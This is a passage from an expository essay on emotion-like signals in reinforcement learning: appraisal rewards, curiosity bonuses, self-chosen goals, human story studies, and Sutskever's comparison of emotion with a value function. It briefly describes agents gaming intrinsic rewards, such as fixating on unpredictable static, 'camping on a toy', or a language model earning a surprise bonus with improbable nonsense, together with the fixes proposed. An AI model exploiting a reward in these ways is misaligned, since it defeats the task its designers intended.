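They then searched for the weights that best helped the agent achieve its goals, and compared the resulting agent with a baseline that had no appraisals.

Novelty and control pull in opposite directions, so they largely duplicate each other. Suppose control is exactly 1 − N, where N is novelty, and the two have weights a and b. Their joint contribution is then

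aN + b(1 − N) = b + (a − b)N

The agent receives b at every step whatever it does, so only a − b matters. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the reward is 0.2 + 0.4N and the agent prefers novelty, whereas with a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the reward is 0.5 − 0.4N and it prefers familiarity. Neither preference has much to do with control in Scherer's sense.

Moerland and colleagues object that the appraisal agent had an estimate of its distance to the goal, which the other agent lacked. The estimate did not always rise with the true distance, but this extra information still makes it hard to tell how much the agent gained from its appraisals.

 

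The choice of baseline also matters. An agent with only extrinsic reward can get stuck, like the worm-hunting agent that did worse than random movement, and almost any push to explore would then look like a benefit of appraisal. Comparing against an ordinary novelty bonus would isolate what the other appraisals add. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva searched for the best weights, so their comparison shows only how a well-tuned mixture performs. Their follow-up, *Learning by Appraising*, again used four appraisal dimensions to guide agents with limited perception.

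Marinier and Laird had tried something similar in 2008 with an agent that learned to navigate a maze. Its whole reward was a combination of appraisals from Scherer's theory, and it learned faster than an agent without them. It too had an estimate of its distance to the goal, and two of its appraisals, control and pleasantness, both measured the absence of obstacles. Marinier's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, develops the model further and uses it to set the learning and exploration rates automatically.

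A later experiment left the choice of signals more open. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe how they bred reward functions by genetic programming, which recombines and mutates formulas and keeps the fittest. The raw material included visit counts, action values and the estimated distance to a goal. Five signals emerged:

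- the extrinsic reward expected from an action
- the action's long-term value
- its advantage, meaning how good it is compared with the best action available
- the predictability of its result
- the novelty of the state, with a negative sign

Combinations of these signals also beat extrinsic reward alone in larger worlds modelled on the game Pac-Man, which is better evidence that they generalize than success in the worlds where they evolved. Distance to the goal was not among the five signals, though two of them come from the agent's value estimates. The evolutionary search could only combine the inputs it was given, and Sequeira and colleagues matched the resulting signals to appraisal dimensions afterwards. The experiment shows that such signals help an agent, but leaves open whether they should be called "emotion".

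These results are hard to compare because most groups built their own test worlds and, as Moerland and colleagues point out, did not use standard ones from the wider reinforcement learning field. Many papers also left out details needed to repeat the work. Most of the worlds were small, so it was unclear whether the methods would scale.

### Curiosity rewards in 2025 and 2026

Mainstream machine learning has used curiosity for longer than the other appraisals. In a well-known version by Pathak and colleagues (2017), the agent predicts what it will observe next and receives a reward when it is wrong, which draws it towards things it doesn't yet understand. However, this also rewards the agent for watching things that are impossible to predict, such as a screen of random static. Its predictions there will always be bad, so it can keep collecting reward forever.

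Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews this failure and the attempts to fix it. One fix is to reward learning progress, the drop in prediction error:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

If the error for a new room falls from 5 to 3, the agent gets a reward of 2, but it gets nothing if the error for the static stays at 5. As another fix, Pathak and colleagues trained a network to work out which action the agent took from what it observed before and after. The features this network relies on mostly concern things the agent can affect, so measuring surprise in those features filters out much of the static.

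With other intrinsic rewards, the agent gets stuck on things it can affect. Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions determine what happens next, measured in bits. Being able to move in four directions is worth 2 bits, while being able to set a dial directly to any of 64 positions is worth 6, so the agent may get more reward by turning the dial indefinitely than by exploring. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". Rewards for gaining information have a similar weakness, because every throw of a fair die provides new information about how the die landed.

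Novelty scores can also be misleading. Some programs rescale them within each batch of experience, so the most unusual episode scores high even when all the episodes have become nearly identical. The agent's reward then stays high while its behaviour becomes less varied.

Belikov doubts that changes to the agent alone can stop camping, and proposes making it unsustainable. Every action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would lose precise control of its movements. Its empowerment would fall until it left the toy to find food. Hunger would then limit curiosity again, without a separate reward for eating. Belikov outlines the experiment but has not yet run it.

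Developers have also used curiosity to train language models. When a model learns to reason by trial and error, a program typically rewards correct answers, and the model's attempts can become increasingly similar. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for surprising answers, meaning those to which the model gave a low probability. A model could earn this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so *CDE* caps it at a set fraction of the original reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and the cap is one third, a surprising correct answer earns at most 1.33, and an answer that earns 0 gets no bonus.

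*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards a model, without external grading, for reasoning whose steps consistently support its answer. The method needs different answers to compare, so it adds a curiosity reward for less probable reasoning steps, with a penalty that prevents a few extremely improbable words from dominating the reward.

In the playroom, the agent received a bonus for surprising events in the world, and could learn from them how the world worked. These bonuses instead reward a language model for its own improbable answers, which helps it try alternatives but need not teach it anything about the world. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses curiosity in a sense closer to the everyday one, as a trigger for search rather than a reward. When its agent is uncertain in an unfamiliar phone app, it looks up information and writes itself a reference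 card.

### Agents that choose their own goals

In all the experiments so far, either a designer or simulated evolution fixed the agent's reward function. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers how an agent could choose its own. People do this all the time, and Gershman's examples include a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Evolution may ultimately explain such behaviour, but Gershman thinks it does little to explain how a person arrives at a particular goal.

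In Gershman's model, the agent picks a goal and receives a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere. It needs some way to choose between goals. If it simply chose the goal with the highest value, it would pick the nearest easy one again and again. Gershman proposes that it choose by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the δs that it can expect while pursuing the goal. If the agent's estimates stay fixed in the meantime, the intermediate estimates cancel, as the potentials do in Ng, Harada and Russell's proof, and leave

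expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

Suppose an agent has three possible goals, with rewards on a larger scale for convenience. The first is worth 9, and the agent knows this. The second is worth 6, but the agent estimates 2. The third is out of reach and worth 0, which the agent also knows. The expected prediction errors are 0, 4 and 0, so the agent pursues the second goal. As it learns how to get there, its estimate rises towards 6 and the goal stops attracting it. The agent therefore does not pursue goals it has mastered or goals it cannot reach.

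The sign of the error matters. If a goal is worth 2 and the agent's estimate is 6, the error is −4, and the agent stays away. An agent that sought errors of either sign would find this goal as attractive as one worth 4 more than its estimate. Gershman also argues that the measure is hard to cheat, because an agent that made every state rewarding would soon come to expect the rewards, and the error would fall to zero.

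Once the agent has chosen a goal, its current estimate of that goal's value is fixed, so the policy that maximises expected prediction error (δ) also maximises value. The two objectives can favour different choices only when the agent compares goals. Gershman also allows a mixture of the two, so that an agent with nothing left to learn would still prefer the more valuable goal.

Gershman cites experiments by Chu and Schulz with four- and five-year-olds as evidence that people choose goals in roughly this way. When an adult asked children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When the adult invited them to play a game of getting the pencil, they tended to choose one they had to jump for. Jumping is an inefficient way to get a pencil, but its result is less certain and tells children more about what they can do. The finding fits the theory, though it would also fit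 a simpler reward for learning progress.

The difficulty is that the agent has no access to a goal's true value. If it could predict that the second goal would turn out 4 better than its estimate, it could raise the estimate immediately, and the expected error would vanish. It needs a separate way to predict which estimates are too low, perhaps from its recent improvement at similar goals. Its estimates must also change slowly enough to stay below the true values for a while. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and leaves open how well it would work with very many goals.

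## Evidence from people, and Sutskever's comparison of emotion with a value function

An emotion signal can help a simulated agent even if it has little to do with human emotion, so the models also need testing on people. In *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023) gave a learning agent four appraisals from Scherer's theory and compared the emotions these implied with people's judgements of what characters in short stories would feel.

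In their opening example, Frank, a trainee, and David, an expert, run into the same fatal computer error during important work. Frank doesn't know what to do and feels desperate. David gets angry because he knows how to fix the error but also how long that will take.

When something happens to the agent, the model computes four numbers:

- Suddenness is 1 minus the share of past occasions on which the same action in the same state had this result. If one click in ten has led to an error, an error has a suddenness of 0.9.
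- Goal relevance is the size of the temporal-difference error δ, multiplied by the learning rate α and without its sign.
- Conduciveness puts αδ on a scale from 0 to 1. An event that turns out as expected scores 0.5, and anything with αδ at or below −1 scores 0.
- Power is the average value of the actions available in the new state, minus the value of the worst one.

Suppose the situation before the error is worth 8 to both men, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Frank can only wait, which is worth −10. David can also wait, or he can repair the computer, which is worth 2. Frank's δ is 0.9 × (−10) − 8 = −17 and David's is 0.9 × 2 − 8 = −6.2. Both are well below −1 when multiplied by α, so the event has a conduciveness of 0 for both men. Frank's power is also 0, because he has only one action and the average value of his actions therefore equals the lowest. David's actions have an average value of −4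 and a lowest value of −10, so his power is 6 before scaling.

Power therefore distinguishes the angry walker from the frightened one, which δ could not do. The formula has odd consequences, though. If David's screen offered eight more useless buttons, each worth −10, his power would drop from 6 to 1.2, although he would still know how to make the repair. If Frank could smash the computer, an action worth −30, his power would rise from 0 to 10.

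A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, then turns the four numbers into emotions. Zhang and colleagues trained it on artificial examples drawn from Scherer's table, which lists the appraisals that go with each emotion. They first converted the table's words, such as "low" and "high", into ranges of numbers. They used people's ratings only to set how strongly the classifier should favour one emotion over several.

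### Tests with stories

Zhang and colleagues wrote eleven stories about people using technology and built a small decision problem by hand for each. In the fear story, Tom's internet connection seems to fail during an entrance exam, and he is no good with computers. In the matching problem, the agent's only action usually leads to a goal worth 10, but sometimes leads to a fault, which can only lead to an error worth −10. The agent learned each problem, and the model computed its appraisals when the character would feel the emotion.

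Participants either rated how strongly the character would feel each emotion or assigned a single emotion to each story. In the table, "variation explained" is the share of the differences in people's answers that the model accounted for, and the error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Emotions | Task | Participants | Variation explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, joy, pride, boredom, fear, sadness, shame | Rate all | 42 | 65% | 0.09 |
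| The same seven | Choose one | 30 | 92% | 0.09 |
| Anxiety, despair, irritation, rage | Rate all | 34 | 29% | 0.04 |
| The same four | Choose one | 34 | 62% | 0.16 |

(One passage of the paper gives 29 participants for the last study, but its other counts give 34.)

The model did best when people had to choose between quite different emotions. When they could rate freely, they gave high ratings to all the positive emotions in a happy story and to all the negative ones in an unhappy story. Ratings of the four negative emotions hardly differed, so the small error of 0.04 is weak evidence for the model, since predicting the same rating for everything would also have come close. In the more informative forced-choice task, participants identified the intended emotion 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

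The stories and the classifier were both based on Scherer's table, and the designers chose how many actions each agent had. Much of the agreement may therefore show only that readers recognise Scherer's patterns. The model also gives nearly identical appraisals for fear and despair, and identical ones for sadness and anxiety. It could not have distinguished the emotions in either pair, but no study showed participants both emotions from the same pair.

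The last study's stories about Frank and David, two students whose online exam suddenly ends, have another problem. David, the expert, has reported the same fault to the school several times and now has to change his holiday plans. He has somebody to blame, a factor the model does not represent, and he can't reopen the exam any more than Frank can. Readers who chose rage for David may have been responding to the school's negligence rather than to his power.

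Participants also judged the feelings of fictional characters rather than reporting their own. Zhang and colleagues accept that stories lack the authenticity of real experience and planned to study real interactions next.

In this model, three of the four appraisals depend on learned values, but no single value is the emotion. Sutskever's comparison is simpler.

### What Sutskever said

Sutskever and Patel were discussing whether people have anything like pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Sutskever recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man stayed articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever wondered whether built-in emotions are part of what enables people to act effectively, and whether pre-training could supply the same thing.

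Patel was the first to suggest that the missing thing sounded like a value function. When asked what the counterpart of emotion in machine learning was, Sutskever answered, "It should be some kind of a value function thing." He added that there was no great analogy, because value functions were not very prominent in current practice.

Sutskever used chess as an illustration. A player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and doesn't need to finish the game to learn from it. Similarly, a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach to a maths problem and finds it unpromising could learn immediately not to start on that approach. In the simple form of training he described, the model learns nothing until it has produced a complete solution. A program then grades the solution, and the grade becomes the training signal for every step.

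Developers can train a model this way without a value function, for example by having it attempt a problem eight times and comparing each attempt's score with the average. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as 0.75 above the average and each wrong one as 0.25 below. But a wrong attempt may contain 900 good steps before the mistake, and all of them get the same −0.25. A good value function would show where the attempt went wrong.

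Patel mentioned a reason given in the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 for leaving out value functions, which is that it may be hard to learn how promising a half-finished solution is. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and expected developers to use value functions in future "if not already". He also conceded that a value function only makes reinforcement learning more efficient, and that developers can get the same results without one, "just more slowly". He thought a more fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people do.

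Later in the conversation, Sutskever gave a narrower version of the comparison. He said the patient perhaps suggests that "the value function of humans is modulated by emotions in some important way", and that evolution hard-coded this. In this version, emotion is separate from the value function and acts on it. He also proposed that emotions are useful because they are simple, since simple mechanisms work in a wide range of situations. They can still fail. His example was hunger (if it counts as an emotion), which guides people badly when food is abundant.

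### The patient who could not decide

Sutskever did not name the patient, but the story resembles that of a man known as EVR or "Elliot", whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio studied in Iowa. Elliot had lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, on both sides of the brain to a tumour. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review of this research, that his memory, attention and knowledge of social rules then tested as normal, but that he could not plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners.

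Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, proposes that the prefrontal cortex stores links between kinds of situation and the emotional states that went with them in the past. When a similar situation comes up, the link brings back the bodily state, or the brain's imitation of it, and this "somatic marker" labels an option as good or bad. The person can then reject some options quickly and reason about the rest. Without markers, the options become "virtually equalized", and the person has to reason through all of them.

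A somatic marker is similar to a value function because it comes from experience and indicates how an option is likely to turn out. Damasio also proposes that markers boost attention and working memory.

The hypothesis also helps to reconcile the sock story with Sutskever's concession. An agent can use a value function to shorten planning as well as to speed up learning, which could explain why a man who learned to dress long ago still needs one to get dressed. With ten options at each of six steps, there are a million sequences to compare. An agent that plans only two steps ahead and relies on its value estimates for the rest has only a hundred. Without those estimates, it could still reach a decision, but more slowly.

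Damasio's group tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100 and every card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from deck B bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250, while ten from deck D bring in $500 and cost $250. Deck B therefore has the higher usual reward but the lower long-run value, averaging −$25 a card compared with +$25 for deck D.

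Healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial region kept preferring the bad ones. In a later study, experimenters measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and indicates arousal. Both groups responded to wins and losses, but only the healthy people also began to respond before drawing a card, and more strongly before drawing from a bad deck. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a more recent review, describes the finding in the same way.

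This is the best evidence for Sutskever's first formulation. The patients still responded to rewards and punishments but seemed to lack the learned anticipation of them. Patients with damage to the amygdala, another region involved in emotion, did not even respond to wins and losses.

Dunn and colleagues collect many reasons for doubt, however:

- The skin response may reflect the size of the stakes. When Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the larger wins and losses, people had the larger response before drawing from the good decks.
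- The response may be a result of knowing which decks are bad. With more detailed questions, Maia and McClelland found that people who chose well could nearly always report roughly how the decks worked.
- Signals from the body may not be needed. Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that abolishes many of these bodily responses, did better at the task than healthy people.
- One patient, RMB, did badly at the task despite normal emotional reactions to pictures.
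- Apathy could explain both the bad choices and the missing anticipation, if patients simply did not care enough about losing.
- The bad decks look good at first, because the penalties come later. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients did as well as healthy people.

The finding about autonomic failure counts against Damasio's account more than Sutskever's comparison, since a value function does not need a body. RMB's case also counts against the comparison less than it appears to, because a person can react normally to a picture and still fail to anticipate a loss. The results with reordered cards are the main difficulty for the comparison. They suggest that the patients could learn which decks were good but had trouble changing a preference once they had formed it, whereas a person with no value function should have done badly in either order.

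*The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, a philosophical critique, separates a general hypothesis about bodily states and decisions from the specific claim that these states anticipate the long-term outcomes of options. Only the specific claim describes something like a value function. The critique argues that neither is adequately supported, and that the gambling task is not a good test of the specific claim.

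Sutskever's retelling also goes further than the medical reports. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary published on the day of the interview, questions whether the man had lost all emotion and whether the damage might also have impaired his thinking. The first doubt is justified if the man was Elliot, because Damasio describes such patients' emotions as "compromised", not absent. Damasio also stresses that their intelligence, memory and attention are normal, which weighs against the second. But Dunn and colleagues note that the damage usually extends beyond the ventromedial region, and that patients who also have poor working memory tend to do worse at the gambling task.

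In an investment game, such patients even did better than healthy people because earlier wins and losses influenced them less.

### Four things emotion could be

Sutskever's remarks fit four parts of a learning agent: its learned values, its prediction errors, its built-in rewards, and whatever adjusts its learning and priorities.

If we take Sutskever's first formulation literally, emotion is a learned value. Singh and colleagues compare how values steer an agent with "incentive salience", the pull of a promising cue on an animal. The missing anticipation in the gambling task also fits this reading. But a state's value is a single number, so value alone isn't enough to distinguish Frank's despair from David's anger.

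The chess example fits prediction error better than it fits a value function. Suppose that losing a piece lowers a player's chance of winning from 60% to 30%. The value function gives both figures, but "I messed up" is a reaction to the drop. If the player's chances then stay at 30%, the value is still low but there is no further error. The example therefore supports Broekens's theory, in which distress is a negative δ, at least as well as it supports Sutskever's wording. The two ideas are closely related, since an agent needs a value function to compute δ.

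Hunger, by contrast, is part of the primary reward system, as it is in the homeostatic models. If it were a learned estimate of how good eating will be, experience would correct it whenever it was too high. A person who overeats gets no such correction, because the food is as enjoyable as expected. The mismatch is in the reward itself, which evolution set when food was scarce and which no longer matches what is good for the person.

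The same goes for the social desires that Sutskever discussed later in the interview. He could see how genes might connect a pleasant smell to reward, but found it mysterious that they could make people care about their social standing, which the brain has to work out from many clues. This is mysterious only if the desire is built in. The essay *Social drives 1* treats such desires as rewards. For example, its "Approval Reward" makes people want their friends to like them and be impressed by them.

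Singh and colleagues warn against equating intrinsic reward with a value function. On their account, if evolution built in an emotion as it did curiosity, the emotion is a reward, and the value function learns to predict it.

Sutskever's second formulation, in which emotions modulate value, fits the models where emotion adjusts learning or priorities. So does his later remark that emotions "or whatever" make people tire of one reward and pursue another, which is roughly what the goal-priority agent did when it switched from energy to fruit. The weakness of this version is that "modulated" could mean many things, and each predicts a different deficit:

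- If emotion set the discount factor γ, losing it might make a patient undervalue delayed rewards. But patients with ventromedial damage discount delayed rewards normally, according to a study that Dunn and colleagues cite.
- If emotion set the learning rate α, losing it might make a patient's estimates change too fast or too slowly. There is some evidence for each. One analysis of the gambling task found that the latest outcome dominated patients' choices, which suggests estimates that change too fast. The reordered cards suggest preferences that change too slowly.

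On either reading of α, the patient has a value function that doesn't update properly. The brain-damage evidence therefore supports the second formulation at least as much as the first, but it does not establish what emotion modulates.

The obvious objection to Sutskever's comparison is that a value function is learned, while he says evolution hard-coded the role of emotion. His best reply comes from the shaping theorem. A bonus of the safe form works like higher starting values, so evolution could have given people an inherited emotional signal that gives the value function a head start. For instance, a child with an inborn fear of heights would act as if cliffs already had a low value, without needing to learn this from a fall. Such a signal speeds up learning and leaves the best policy unchanged, which agrees with Sutskever's concession that a value function only affects speed.

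The reply works only for emotions of that kind. A desire for status gives people something new to pursue, and boredom can end a pursuit that is still rewarding. Both can change which course of action is best, which a head start in value estimates cannot do.
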